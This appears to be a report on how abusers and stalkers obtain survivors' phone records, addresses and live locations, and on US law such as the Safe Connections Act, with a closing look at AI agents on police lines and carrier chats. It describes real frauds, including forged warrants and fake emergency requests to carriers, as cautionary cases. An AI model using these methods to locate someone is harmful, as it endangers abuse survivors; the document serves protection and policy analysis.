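The rules in eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information* require US carriers to send the FCC a yearly summary of customer complaints about the unauthorised release of their records. These summaries could help show how common the problem is, but the rules don't require carriers to say whether the person who got the records was a partner, a fraudster or a data broker.

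### American law on phone records

Pretexting for phone records is a federal crime in the United States. The *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006*, which became law in January 2007, covers anyone who obtains confidential phone records by lying to a carrier's staff or to the customer, supplying a false document, or getting into a customer's online account without permission. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, including for people who sell such records or knowingly buy them without the customer's permission. A stalker who pays a data broker to get the records is therefore also committing a crime.

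Congress warned in the act's opening findings that releasing phone records may further domestic violence or stalking. A court can add up to five years to the sentence if the offender knew the records might be used for either crime or to violate a protection order.

The act has two important gaps for survivors. It covers only records held by phone companies, including internet phone services, so it does not cover someone who lies to a shop or an energy supplier to get a customer's address. It also applies only to deception or unauthorised access, so it does not cover an abuser who is the account holder and asks for the records.

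The FCC tightened its own rules in the same year and described the new safeguards as a response to pretexting (FCC, 2007). Under the current rules, a carrier may discuss call details with someone who phones in only if the caller first gives a password. Staff may not prompt the caller for it by asking for account information or "readily available biographical information", which includes a home address, date of birth, mother's maiden name and Social Security number, or its last four digits. These are the facts a former spouse is most likely to know, and American carriers have been barred from relying on them for call records for almost two decades.

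The ban covered only call details, and in 2019 Lee and colleagues still found two carriers accepting personal facts as proof of identity for a SIM swap. Someone who takes over a number can receive every new call and message, which is arguably worse than seeing a list of old ones.

The fallback for a forgotten password can also expose a survivor's call records to her abuser. A carrier may send the records to the customer's "address of record", which must have been on the account for at least 30 days. The waiting period stops an impostor from changing the address and immediately asking for the records. But if a survivor has just moved, the only address that qualifies may be the home she left, where the abuser still opens the post. The carrier may instead call the phone number on the account, which is safe only if she still controls it.

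In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold the FCC's power to fine carriers, in a case about the sale of access to customers' locations (Bode, 2026). The ruling rejected challenges to nearly $200 million in fines against the three largest carriers for failing to protect customer data, according to Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines*. The FCC's expanded rules on telling customers about data breaches are less certain to stand. A federal appeals court upheld them but then agreed to rehear the case before all its judges, according to Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told*. Without these notices, a survivor may have no way to learn that a carrier has given her records to someone else.

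Another FCC proposal would require prepaid carriers to collect and keep their customers' personal information, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Proposal to End Anonymous Prepaid Phones Sparks Privacy Backlash* (2026). This could create more records for an abuser to try to obtain. At present, a survivor can buy a prepaid phone without leaving much personal information for anyone to find. If the rule passes, her safety will depend more on how well the carrier checks callers who claim to be her.

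## How addresses, live location and visits are obtained

A stalker may only want to know where his victim lives, where her phone is now, or whether she comes to the door. A company or public body can reveal any of these without letting him log in to any account, and in many recorded cases it did so without anyone trying to deceive it.

### A broker who did not know the buyer

In July 1999 a man ordered a New Hampshire woman's date of birth from Docusearch, a website that sold personal information. Over the next six weeks he also ordered her Social Security number, her home address and the address of her workplace. The searches cost him $204. Docusearch got the Social Security number from a credit reporting agency and then ran a search on it to find the home address. For the workplace, a subcontractor phoned the woman, lied about who was calling and why, and got her to say where she worked.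 In October the man drove there, shot her dead as she left work and killed himself. These facts come from the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's ruling on the broker's legal duties to her, *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003).

The caller used pretexting to deceive the victim herself rather than a company. Docusearch's own failure was to sell the results without knowing who the buyer was or why he wanted them. The court held that investigators and information brokers must take reasonable care not to put the subject of a search at unreasonable risk, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of such a sale.

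The court gave the work address less protection, ruling out a claim for intrusion on the woman's privacy if the public could easily see where she worked. That rule makes sense for most people, but much less sense for a survivor who has moved and changed jobs to get away from someone. The court did allow a claim over the deceptive call under the state's consumer protection law.

The ruling covers investigators and brokers in one state. A court might extend the duty to a phone company or shop that tells a caller where a customer lives, because the danger is much the same, but this court did not have to decide that.

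### Addresses sent out by mistake

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), which enforces UK data protection law, reprimanded seven organisations between June 2022 and August 2023 for data breaches that affected victims of domestic abuse. Four of the seven had given a victim's safe address to her alleged abuser.

Bolton at Home, a housing association, was helping a woman who wanted to leave her husband. It left a message on his phone with details of the address she planned to move to. Wakefield Council sent a father court papers that included the address of his children and their mother. She and the children had to move into emergency accommodation the same day. Her previous home had been broken into.

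A hospital trust in Dorset had a standing procedure of printing every recipient's full postal address on letters sent to several people, without asking them. This caused a breach when one such letter went to a patient's ex-partner. Automating correspondence doesn't remove the problem. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had not tested the software it used to black out parts of documents. The blacked-out text reappeared in print, and an ex-partner with a history of domestic violence received someone's address.

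The other three reprimands involved similar carelessness. A law firm sent a family's home address to the children's birth father, who was in prison for raping their mother. South Wales Police identified women who had asked whether a man had a record of abuse, giving their names either to him or to his partner. A social worker at Nottinghamshire County Council sent an unredacted report on two children to their mother's ex-partners.

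In November 2023 the ICO also reprimanded Charnwood Borough Council. The council had written to a woman about her new address but posted the letter to her old one, where she had lived with her ex-partner. He opened and read it. American carriers run the same risk when they send call records to a customer's "address of record".

To prevent these breaches, the organisations needed a reliable way to update an address everywhere at once, and staff who checked where a message was going before sending it. The ICO also recommended alerts on the files of people at risk. Better identity checks probably wouldn't have prevented any of the breaches, because no impostor was involved.

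All eight reprimands describe errors by staff, procedures or software, and none describes deception. The evidence therefore shows abusers getting addresses through clerical error more often than trickery, but only among breaches that came to light. A misdirected letter is easy to recognise as a mistake, whereas successful impersonation is seldom discovered. Most of the organisations were also public bodies dealing with housing, courts or children, which tend to write to both parents. Computing's *Public bodies expose victims' details to domestic abusers* reports that the ICO could not say how widespread the problem was.

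### Why carriers answer urgent police requests

A mobile phone regularly contacts the nearest cell site, so carriers know roughly where their customers are, as the US Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). Carriers also hold more precise data, intended for emergency crews, that can sometimes place a phone inside a building, according to the technology news site Motherboard.

American police normally need a search warrant for precise location data. Getting one takes time, so the law makes an exception for emergencies. The Stored Communications Act, which governs when communications companies may release customer records, lets a company give them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait. The company may refuse. No judge reviews the request first, so the carrier's staff must decide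 whether the officer is genuine and whether the emergency is real. They can check the officer's identity with a phone call, but they usually have to take the emergency on trust.

Carriers have good reasons to cooperate. AT&T told Motherboard that it helps find kidnapping victims and people who have attempted suicide. Survivors also benefit from the exception, since a woman abducted by her ex-partner may depend on the carrier responding quickly.

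John Edens, a skip tracer (someone who finds people who owe money or have run away), abused this exception in October and November 2014. He claimed to be a deputy US marshal and sent a carrier emergency forms about children who had supposedly been kidnapped, according to *Sandy Springs Man Sentenced to Prison for Impersonating a U.S. Marshal*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia. He used the locations he obtained to repossess cars. He pleaded guilty to six counts of impersonating a federal officer, and in February 2016 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

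Motherboard identified the carrier as T-Mobile and found in court records that Edens had a 2011 conviction for aggravated stalking and harassing phone calls, and a 2006 conviction for battery against his wife. Prosecutors in the marshal case wrote that he went to one woman's home "at all hours of the night" and turned up at her workplace. His motive seems to have been money, and neither account suggests that he was looking for a former partner. But the case shows that a man with a stalking conviction could get a carrier to send him the live location of a stranger's phone. T-Mobile had no reason to look up his convictions because it believed he was a marshal, but a call to the Marshals Service would presumably have exposed him.

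Many other people may have done what Edens did. A skip tracer who had bought phone locations told Motherboard she believed one of her sellers had obtained thousands. A second source, from the bail industry, said they knew many people who did this. Both worked in trades that use such data, so they were well placed to know, but their claims came without supporting records.

### A forged warrant

A stalker can also get phone records with a fake search warrant. *Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of North Carolina, describes the case of Robert Glauner, who communicated briefly online with a woman in 2023 and began stalking her when she rejected further contact. He wrote fake search warrants for her phone records, put a real judge's name on them and sent them to Verizon, which gave him the records. He used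 them to contact her family, friends and workplace, then drove from New Mexico to North Carolina, threatening her on the way. He had a knife and rope when police arrested him there on 6 November 2023. He pleaded guilty to charges including stalking and three counts of fraud in obtaining confidential phone records, and in April 2025 a judge sentenced him to 65 months in prison.

The woman sued Verizon, and her complaint describes how one disclosure undid the steps she had taken to keep Glauner away. She had given him only an alias, according to Law & Crime's *'Pick me up a f—ing rifle'*. She had blocked him and, on police advice, changed her number. KION, a television station, reported her allegation that she told her local Verizon store about the harassment when she changed it. Her lawyer said the new number gave her about ten days of peace. According to Bromell (2024) in *News Roundup*,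 Verizon then gave Glauner her full name, new number and address. The complaint says he also received call logs with her relatives' numbers.

If she did tell the store, one part of the company knew that someone was harassing this customer while another part was answering his request. Nothing in the complaint indicates that the store's information reached the team that handles police requests.

That team also missed several warning signs. The request came from a personal email account. The police department had no detective by the name Glauner used, according to PhoneArena's *Verizon is allegedly suckered into giving a female customer's home address*, and the judge sat in a different county from the one on the warrant. Verizon's published rule was to accept only "valid legal demands", but a forged warrant passes as valid unless somebody checks with the court or the police.

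Glauner pressed for a quick answer, but urgency does not explain the mistake. According to the complaint, Verizon took up to nine days to send everything, which left plenty of time for a phone call.

Glauner may have done this before. When he sent the requests, the sheriff in San Diego already wanted him on a charge of stalking an ex-girlfriend. PhoneArena quotes a police report from that case saying that she had changed her number four times in four months and that he kept getting the new one, though the report does not explain how.

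### What carriers check now

Some years before the Glauner case, Motherboard asked carriers about fake requests. T-Mobile said a dedicated legal team checked whether each emergency request was lawful and who was making it. The team handled thousands of requests a year. The company said fraud was rare and that it added safeguards after incidents where they were needed. Sprint, then a separate carrier, said it asked for details such as an operator number and a callback number for the agency. AT&T said it had safeguards but did not discuss them publicly, and Verizon did not reply.

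These answers are hard to assess. A callback helps only if staff look up the agency's number themselves, because an impostor will give them a number he answers. None of the carriers said how many fake requests it had caught, and T-Mobile's claim that fraud is rare can only reflect the cases it noticed.

An official email address has also become weaker proof that a request comes from the police. In November 2024 the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were sending such requests from compromised government accounts in the United States and abroad. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that stolen police logins were being sold on criminal forums. A rule against personal email accounts would have stopped Glauner, but it would not stop somebody who had bought a real officer's login. SecurityWeek notes that hacking groups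 such as Lapsus$ have used fake emergency requests. The FBI's warning concerned criminals in general, and an abusive ex-partner is probably less likely to use a stolen police account himself, although he can pay someone else to send the request.

Genuine officials can misuse the system as well. Securus, a company that located phones for law enforcement, required officers to upload a warrant or similar authority. According to reports cited in the Supreme Court's opinion, a Missouri sheriff got location data after uploading "utterly irrelevant materials". A callback to his office would have confirmed the request, so someone would have had to read the documents to stop him.

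### The fines for selling location data

Securus got its data through a trade that the carriers had set up. Until 2019, they sold customers' live locations through intermediaries to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. The controls on resale were poor. Reporters paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a test phone (Constantin, 2026, *Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine*). A stalker with the right contact could presumably have bought the same search.

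In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, which T-Mobile had since taken over, $12 million. It found that they had not taken reasonable steps to keep location data confidential. The fines were for programmes that sold this data, but the same duty ought to apply when a carrier gives a location to someone posing as a marshal.

The carriers paid the fines and then challenged them in court, arguing that they should have had a jury trial first. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the penalties against T-Mobile and Sprint in 2025, according to EPIC's *DC Circuit Affirms FCC Privacy Authorities in Location Data Action Against Sprint/T-Mobile* (2025). Two other appeals courts reached opposite conclusions in the AT&T and Verizon cases, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear.

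Its June 2026 ruling for the FCC treated the fines as only preliminary. A carrier does not have to pay one. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue but can choose not to. If the department sues, it must prove the whole case to a jury, and the FCC's findings carry no weight.

The carriers then tried to get their money back. In August the Supreme Court refused to amend its ruling to help Verizon. On 7 December it rejected T-Mobile's attempt to recover $92 million for itself and Sprint, according to *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund* (Neenan, 2026). AT&T could still get its money back because the Supreme Court returned its case to an appeals court, which will hear arguments on 2 February 2027.

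Commentators disagree about how much power the FCC still has to enforce its rules. Constantin thinks the ruling weakened its main means of enforcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), considers the ruling a victory for the FCC, since companies will often settle to avoid years of proceedings. But the firm accepts that the government may take years to sue to collect a fine, if it sues at all. Large carriers can wait that long, so Constantin is probably closer to the truth about them.

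Either way, such fines do little to help a survivor directly. The abuses became public in 2018, and one of the refund claims will still be in court nine years later. At best, the prospect of a fine makes carriers more careful.

### Police visits, deliveries and breakdowns

A welfare check is a police visit to see whether someone is safe. Anyone worried about a friend or relative can ask for one. The lawyer for Glauner's victim alleged that he phoned the police and insisted that they check on her at home. Law & Crime does not report whether officers went or what he hoped to gain. He seems to have had her address already, but a visit could still have frightened her or shown him that she was home.

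An abuser who does not have the address could report that a partner who has fled is missing or suicidal, and leave the police to find her. The police might send her carrier an emergency disclosure request, which would pass every check because the officers and their concern are both real. How much the abuser learns depends on what the police tell him. They can say that she is safe without saying where she is or which town they found her in. A false report of violence could also bring armed officers to her door, a tactic known as swatting. Both tactics are plausible because the police have to take worried callers seriously, but the Glauner allegation is weak evidence of how often abusers use them.

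Companies that send people or goods to a customer's home also hold information a stalker could use. Suppose a survivor forgets to remove her ex-partner from an old shopping account and orders something to her new home. He could find the address in the order history, or phone the delivery firm and ask where the parcel is going. A clinic might send an appointment reminder to a phone he still has, telling him where and when he could wait for her. Messages can easily reach the wrong person, as happened when Bolton at Home left a voicemail about a new home on a husband's phone.

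Roadside assistance combines several of these weaknesses because the company needs the car's live location to send a tow truck, and couples often share one breakdown policy. If the policy is in the abuser's name, he may be able to ask where the truck went. It is uncertain whether breakdown companies would tell him, and it probably depends on whether anyone there has thought about the question.

Staff and software could close some of these gaps by asking callers to state the delivery address and never reading it out. A customer whose parcel is late could still get help, but an ex-partner trying to find the address would not learn it. This does not help when a shared account displays the address on screen. In that case, the survivor or the company has to separate the account.

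### AI on police and emergency lines

By late 2025, some American emergency centres used AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines to take routine reports, such as noise complaints, and pass urgent calls to a person. In England, Thames Valley Police and the Hampshire force introduced a chat assistant called Bobbi for non-emergency questions. On emergency lines, AI mostly helped human call-takers by transcribing and translating.

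Requests for welfare checks often come in on non-emergency lines, so an AI agent may well be the first to take a call from an abuser who wants one. If the agent only takes down details and a person decides what to do, the main risk is that the agent's summary could leave out warning signs. A human call-taker might notice that a "worried husband" sounds angry, or that he is more interested in where his wife is than in how she is. But software that can search earlier calls might detect that the same man has asked about the same woman four times in a month, speaking to a different person each time.

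A survivor who calls the police with her abuser in the room may have to pretend that she is phoning about something trivial. Experienced call-takers sometimes recognise this and switch to questions she can answer with yes or no. An AI agent that takes her words literally could file a noise complaint. It seems reckless for police forces to put an agent on the line without first testing it with staged calls of this kind.

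The agent should also be unable to look up whether officers have visited an address or spoken to someone there, because that would be the most useful thing the line could tell a caller who is trying to find a survivor.

### Speed against safety

A carrier that demanded a court order for every location request would sometimes respond too late to save someone who has been kidnapped or is close to suicide. But if it answered every urgent email, it would eventually send a survivor's location to a stalker who might kill her.

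How long a company should delay emergency requests to check them depends on how many are fake. T-Mobile's thousands of emergency requests a year must include many where a life is at risk. If fraud is as rare as the company says, long delays would harm more people than they protected. The case for a short delay is much stronger, because staff can find an agency's number and call it in a few minutes, and that call would probably have exposed both Edens and Glauner. But even a few minutes could matter in the worst emergencies, and a small police department may not answer at night.

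A carrier could save most of that time by giving the location to local emergency dispatchers instead of the person requesting it. T-Mobile emailed Edens a link to a map of his target's location. If it had phoned the dispatchers for that area instead, officers could have gone straight to the supposed kidnapping, and Edens would have gained nothing. T-Mobile would not have needed to check first whether he was a marshal. The dispatchers would have wasted some time on a false alarm, but that is a minor harm.

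This would not stop a dishonest officer who can ask the dispatchers himself. Carriers could help by sending each police agency a regular list of the emergency requests made in its name, so that a supervisor could ask about any that nobody recognised. Telling the customer afterwards would be fairer still, but if her abuser reads her messages, the notice might reveal that she had gone to the police.

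Ordinary warrants don't pose this dilemma, because a carrier can confirm them with the court before it releases anything. Welfare checks are also easier to handle, because police can visit at once in case the danger is real and then ask the woman what, if anything, she wants the caller to know.

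## Line separation laws

In the United States, the *Safe Connections Act of 2022* lets a survivor take her phone line, with its number, out of her abuser's account. Better checks on callers and police requests do not help her while the line is on his contract. Mobile carriers must make the change within two business days of a complete request. The FCC's order *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023) put the act into practice and gives the details. Carriers have had to follow the order's line separation rules since 15 July 2024, the date set in the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Compliance Date of July 15, 2024* (2024).

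### Who can ask

The act covers adult victims of actual or alleged crimes such as domestic violence, sexual assault, stalking or sex trafficking. It does not require a conviction. The FCC interpreted the list broadly to include economic and technological abuse. An adult who cares for a victim can also apply, so a mother can act for a child whom the father has abused, even if she has no line on the plan.

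People under 18 cannot apply, even if they are legally independent of their parents. The FCC concluded that it had no power to change the age limit and could only encourage carriers to help.

Except for carers, survivors qualify only if they and the abuser each use a line on the same contract, and either of them can hold it. The act would not have helped the woman whose phone records Verizon sent to Robert Glauner, because she and Glauner had never shared a plan. Prepaid plans and plans from companies that resell another carrier's service count, but large business contracts do not.

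Verizon argued that the act entitled each survivor to separate only one line, and that it was unclear whether Congress meant to cover devices such as tablets that have a phone number only nominally. The FCC rejected both arguments. If a survivor could take only her phone, the abuser might keep tracking her through any device that stayed on his account.

### What she has to prove

The survivor must send a document showing that someone on the plan has abused her or a person in her care. This can be an affidavit (a signed formal statement) from a licensed health professional or social worker, a court employee or someone who works for a victim service. It can also be an official record, such as a police report, a criminal charge or a restraining order. The FCC accepts records of any age from any government body, including a child and family agency. The document should name both people and state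 that the abuse happened or that someone alleged it.

Documenting the abuse may be fairly easy for a woman in a shelter, because a worker there can sign the affidavit and she doesn't have to go to the police. It is much harder for someone who still lives with the abuser and has told nobody. Hospital notes about a survivor's injuries are not enough unless the person who treated her also signs an affidavit.

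Carriers may, but don't have to, check whether a document looks genuine, for instance by confirming that the organisation named on it exists. They must not contact that organisation, question the survivor about what happened or judge whether her account is true. To refuse a request as fraudulent, a carrier must reasonably believe that the request is or may be fraudulent.

### Making the request

Carriers must offer at least two ways to apply that don't involve visiting a shop. The FCC's examples include web form, email, post, phone and website chat. A survivor can send photos or screenshots of her documents, and an advocate or friend can prepare the request for her. She also chooses how the carrier contacts her, which matters if the abuser reads her email.

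The carrier must try to confirm that she uses the line. If she is not the account holder, it may know nothing about her except her number. The FCC accepted that the only practical way to check may be to send a code to her phone or ask about her recent calls.

Boost Mobile's *Safe Connections Act Public Notice* sensibly tells survivors to have an email address unconnected to the abuser, but it also lists the account owner's contact information among the things they will need. Under the FCC's rules, a carrier may ask for the account's main phone number, address or PIN only if it makes clear that the survivor can leave them out. A survivor who reads Boost's list and doesn't know which details her husband gave the company might reasonably conclude that she can't apply.

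All employees who may handle line separation requests must know how to help the survivor or whom to refer them to. Verizon told the FCC that it had a specially trained team. The FCC praised this approach but did not require it, because small carriers might not be able to staff such a team. The rule refers to employees, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent that answers a carrier's website chat.

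The carrier must keep the request confidential and destroy her documents within 90 days, unless police make a legitimate request for them. Police need a court order to see anything about the request. EPIC's *FCC Implements Safe Connections Act to Support Survivors of Domestic Violence, Citing EPIC Coalition Concerns* credits this protection to comments EPIC filed with survivor groups. This requirement should help a survivor whose abuser is a police officer. It helps less against someone like Glauner, who forged a judge's name, unless the carrier checks the order with the court.

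### Two business days

The carrier has until the close of business on the second business day after it receives the request to separate the line, so a survivor who applies on a Friday evening may have to wait until Tuesday. The National Domestic Violence Hotline asked for a faster track in emergencies, but the FCC doubted that carriers could tell which requests were urgent.

According to AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024), the carrier's two business days begin only when it has all the required documents. If it rejects a survivor's request and she corrects the mistake, she may have to wait another two business days.

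If the abuser found out about the request in that time, he could cancel her line or move her number to another SIM card or company. To prevent this, the carrier must lock the account as soon as it can after receiving a complete request. If he has put his own lock on the account, the carrier must override it for her.

### What the carrier may not charge or demand

A carrier may not charge a fee for a separation, including an early termination fee. It may not require the account holder's approval, make the survivor stay as a customer, or refuse because the account has an unpaid balance. It also may not make the separation conditional on a higher price for the people who remain on the plan.

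The survivor starts paying for her own service on the day the carrier transfers the line. She doesn't take over the payments on the phone itself unless she bought it, chooses to keep it or a court orders her to pay.

Old debts stay with the person who held the account before the separation. This is fair to a survivor who leaves her abuser's plan. But if the account is in her name and she has his line removed, she still owes the old debts, presumably including any he ran up. Bellini found abusers running up debt on survivors' accounts.

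A carrier also may not refuse a separation because of bad credit. Once the line is on its own account, however, the carrier can apply its usual terms, which may include requiring automatic payments or a credit card as security. The FCC urged carriers to be flexible and to suggest alternatives such as a prepaid plan. Even so, a woman whose husband controlled all the money could separate her line from his account and then struggle to keep it in service.

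### When a carrier can refuse

The act excuses a carrier when operational or technical limitations prevent it from carrying out a separation. The FCC declined to list what qualifies because carriers' systems differ so much, but it ruled out the excuse for any carrier whose existing systems can complete the separation within two business days. Carriers must also take reasonable steps towards being able to perform every kind of separation the act allows.

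A carrier that relies on the exception has two business days to tell the survivor, explain the problem and offer any alternative it can, such as separating her line at the end of the billing cycle. It must also tell her about starting a new account, though she could lose her number if she does.

The exception matters most to a survivor who wants to keep the plan and have the abuser's line removed. The carriers' trade groups said carriers could not open a new account for the abuser without his knowledge and consent. The FCC suggested putting his line in a temporary account and contacting him afterwards, but it does not require this. It expects most survivors who do not hold the account to leave it instead.

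### What the account holder learns

Line separation is only partly secret, although Boost's notice says the law lets survivors "secretly separate" their lines. AT&T's guide says the company will not contact the account holder beforehand, but he gets an alert when the separation happens. Verizon argued that Congress wanted to keep the abuser from seeing the separation at all. The FCC replied that the act itself allows notice to the account holder.

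If the survivor isn't the account holder, the act requires the carrier to tell her the date it plans to notify the abuser who is. The FCC wants her to have that date as soon as is feasible after she applies. It encouraged carriers to delay the notice but did not require them to. Carriers must not tell him that she has asked for a new SIM card as part of the separation. If he shares the plan but doesn't hold the account, they must not tell him that her line has left the plan.

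Even without a notice, an account holder will probably find out soon that a survivor has separated her line. The line will disappear from his bill and his app, and the carrier's location feature should stop showing him her phone. An automatic message about an account change could reach him even earlier, and the FCC told carriers to watch for such messages. Several groups warned the FCC that one of the most dangerous times for a victim is when the abuser realises she is trying to leave. For some survivors, the separation date may be the most important thing the carrier tells them, because they can arrange to be somewhere safe by then.

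### A four-line plan

Suppose a man holds a phone contract with four lines. He uses one, his brother uses another, and his wife and their ten-year-old daughter use the other two. The wife is staying with a friend and wants to take her line and her daughter's off the contract.

A worker at a victim service signs an affidavit that names the couple and describes the abuse. The wife signs a second one stating that her daughter, who uses the third line, is in her care. She does not need a notary or evidence that he abused the daughter. On Thursday evening, she borrows a laptop, fills in the carrier's web form, gives a new email address and picks a prepaid plan.

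The carrier sends a code to the mother's phone to check that she uses it. It may not call or text her daughter's phone to confirm the line separation request. NCTA, a cable industry group, wanted carriers to be able to do that, but the FCC refused because children might be with the abuser at the time. In this case, the daughter is with her father until Sunday, so a text to her phone could reveal the request to him.

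The carrier locks the account, tells the wife when it will notify her husband and has until the close of business on Monday to move the two lines. He and his brother stay on the old contract, and any unpaid bills stay with it. If the husband then complains that the request was fraudulent, the carrier must keep a valid separation in place and note his complaint on file.

He still has ways to monitor and contact her. The carrier may leave the records of her past calls on his account, so he could work out whom she turned to for help. He still knows both numbers. When the daughter next visits him, he can search her phone or install spyware on it. The wife can ask for new numbers, but the daughter may give hers to her father.

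### Calls to abuse hotlines

The FCC's order also adopted a proposal, backed by EPIC and survivor groups, to keep calls and texts to abuse hotlines off the logs customers see. The rule applies to landline and mobile companies, and covers paper bills, apps and what staff read out over the phone. Companies must omit the whole entry, because a blanked-out number would still make an abuser curious. They must keep internal records of the calls, which police or a court may need later.

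It does not cover a business's own phone system or the list of recent calls stored on the phone, which she has to delete herself.

Companies can hide these calls only if they know which numbers belong to hotlines. EPIC (2022) supported a national database of those numbers but thought that logistical questions remained, and the work has been slow. The FCC first aimed for a December 2024 deadline for larger companies, provided the database was ready. It published the database's format only that month and set a new deadline of 20 August 2025, according to tlp.law's *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024). Smaller companies got until at least February 2026.

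Those dates were also conditional, because no company has to comply until at least two months after the FCC announces that a first version of the list is ready for testing. It is unclear whether the FCC has made that announcement. A survivor in late 2026 therefore can't be sure that her carrier hides these calls, and calling from a friend's phone is safer.

### How many survivors have used the law

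The best available figures are for a subsidy linked to the act, which gives survivors in financial hardship who have asked for a line separation up to $9.25 a month off phone or internet service for six months. Lifeline, an existing programme for people on low incomes, provides the subsidy. The FCC's *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025) counted 5,429 applications between September 2024 and the start of December 2025. Of these, 2,469 qualified under Lifeline's ordinary rules. Only 17 of the other 2,960 qualified as survivors under the act, and two people enrolled.

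These are counts of subsidy applications, so they leave out any survivor who separated her line but never asked for the discount. The report has no count of line separations, and the act does not appear to require carriers to publish one. Carriers could probably supply a count, because the act lets them keep a record showing that a survivor met the conditions.

Nearly all of the 2,960 applicants failed because they did not send documents supporting a line separation request, which suggests a serious problem with the paperwork. Some may never have requested a separation, perhaps because they did not share a plan with the abuser or had not heard of the process. Others may have asked their carrier but not kept the confirmation. The FCC blamed both the requirement to request a separation first and a lack of public awareness.

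It also sent a survey to about 2,500 organisations, including survivor services and phone companies, but only 3.4% of the surveys came back. Asked whether survivors could get a line separation without much difficulty, 16 respondents said yes, eight said no and 53 did not know. These are far too few responses to judge how carriers are doing, but it is worrying that most respondents did not know, since some of them work with survivors every day.

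The subsidy may also have come too late in the process. Respondents estimated, on average, that 46% of survivors had no phone they could reliably use for calls when they first asked for help. Someone in that position needs a phone before she can do much with a separated line.

### What the states had tried

Some states acted before Congress, and they set very different standards of proof. Since 2016, section 6347 of California's Family Code has let a judge order a carrier to transfer a survivor's number, and those of children in her care, into her name. With a court order, the carrier doesn't have to decide whom to believe. But going to court takes time, and the other side gets notice and a hearing, so the abuser learns of the survivor's plan before she has her line.

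New York allowed survivors to certify their own status. The federal act is stricter, requiring a document but not a court order. It leaves in place any state law that demands less proof, so survivors in New York could still certify their own status.

### The dispute over proof

EPIC and several survivor organisations wanted the FCC to accept self-certification nationwide. The FCC was sympathetic but decided that the act did not allow it, because Congress had listed the acceptable documents in detail and left out self-certification, even though it probably knew about New York's law. The FCC did not find that self-certification had led to fraud in New York. It also gave no figures on false claims there, which would be the most useful evidence in this dispute.

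The argument against requiring documents is that the requirement excludes the people with the least help. A survivor has to tell a professional about the abuse, get something in writing and keep it where the abuser will not find it. The subsidy figures fit this argument but do not prove it, because most applicants lacked evidence of a separation request, which is different from lacking evidence of abuse.

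Carriers worry about false claims, and the most dangerous ones for survivors would come from abusers. If a survivor holds the account, her abuser could present himself as the victim and ask the carrier to remove her line or give him their child's. He could also pose as her. The identity check may be no stronger than questions about recent calls, which Lee and colleagues found easy to defeat. Anyone who passes it can also get a new SIM card as part of the request.

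The documents make such claims only somewhat harder. An allegation is enough, so an abuser who has reported his partner to the police may have a document that qualifies. The carrier isn't allowed to judge whether the report is true, and it doesn't have to check for forgeries, so a convincing fake would probably get through. The carrier also has to keep a valid separation in place when the other person objects. This rule protects a real survivor from her husband's complaint, but it would work against her if he had obtained the separation.

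In its report, the FCC considered significant fraud in the subsidy unlikely because only two people had enrolled. Low enrollment is not evidence about false separation requests, because an abuser could make one without applying for the subsidy.

The act requires the same proof however the request would affect other people, which seems to be its main weakness. As with shared cars, a request that takes little from the other person should require less proof. A woman's own statement should be enough to move her own line, provided the carrier has confirmed that she is the one who uses it. It makes sense to ask for a document when she wants to remove another adult's line or take over a child's. Australia has gone further and generally bars phone companies from demanding evidence of abuse.

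A stronger identity check would probably protect survivors better than more paperwork. But if the check depends on information that only the account holder has, such as the PIN, it will shut out the people Congress wanted to help.

### What line separation cannot stop

Moving a line changes who controls the contract but not what is on the phone, so any spyware the abuser has installed will keep working. Several groups raised this with the FCC, which called the danger serious but decided that the act did not cover other companies' software. It does expect carriers to make sure their own apps no longer show the abuser the survivor's location or account. A survivor who suspects spyware can ask for a new SIM card when she requests the separation and use her old number on a different phone.

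She also has to deal with accounts unrelated to the carrier, such as her email, her phone's backups, a shared car app or an old shopping account. No single request covers them all, and each company has its own process, if it has one.

If the carrier makes a mistake, such as notifying him before the date it gave her, she may have no claim for damages. The act protects carriers from liability for anything they do or fail to do in complying with it. The FCC can still take action against them, but that can take years, as it did in the location data cases.

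## What AI service agents do with account requests

A survivor who uses her carrier's website chat to request a line separation may reach an AI service agent, and so may an abuser trying to get into her account. The agent's permissions determine what either person can get from it. Some agents can only explain how a process works, while others can read a customer's records, change contact details or restore a locked-out customer's access.

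### What companies let the agents do

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a fairly detailed list of what its AI support assistant can do. It previewed the assistant in December 2025 and began rolling it out worldwide in March 2026. According to Meta (2026), the assistant could answer any support question. On Facebook it could also reset passwords, manage privacy settings and update profile settings, and Instagram was to get these functions later. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page, also lists changing a user's contact information and setting up two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, after the password. According to the same page, the assistant gives guidance based on the user's "account, device, and recent activity", so it must be able to read some of the user's records.

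For someone who is already logged in, the assistant mostly does what the settings menu does, and an abuser who has got into a survivor's account could use either. The bigger risk comes from helping people who can't log in, which Meta started doing in selected cases in the United States and Canada. People who are locked out can't pass the normal check, so the company has to accept other evidence of who they are, and an impostor will also claim to be locked out.

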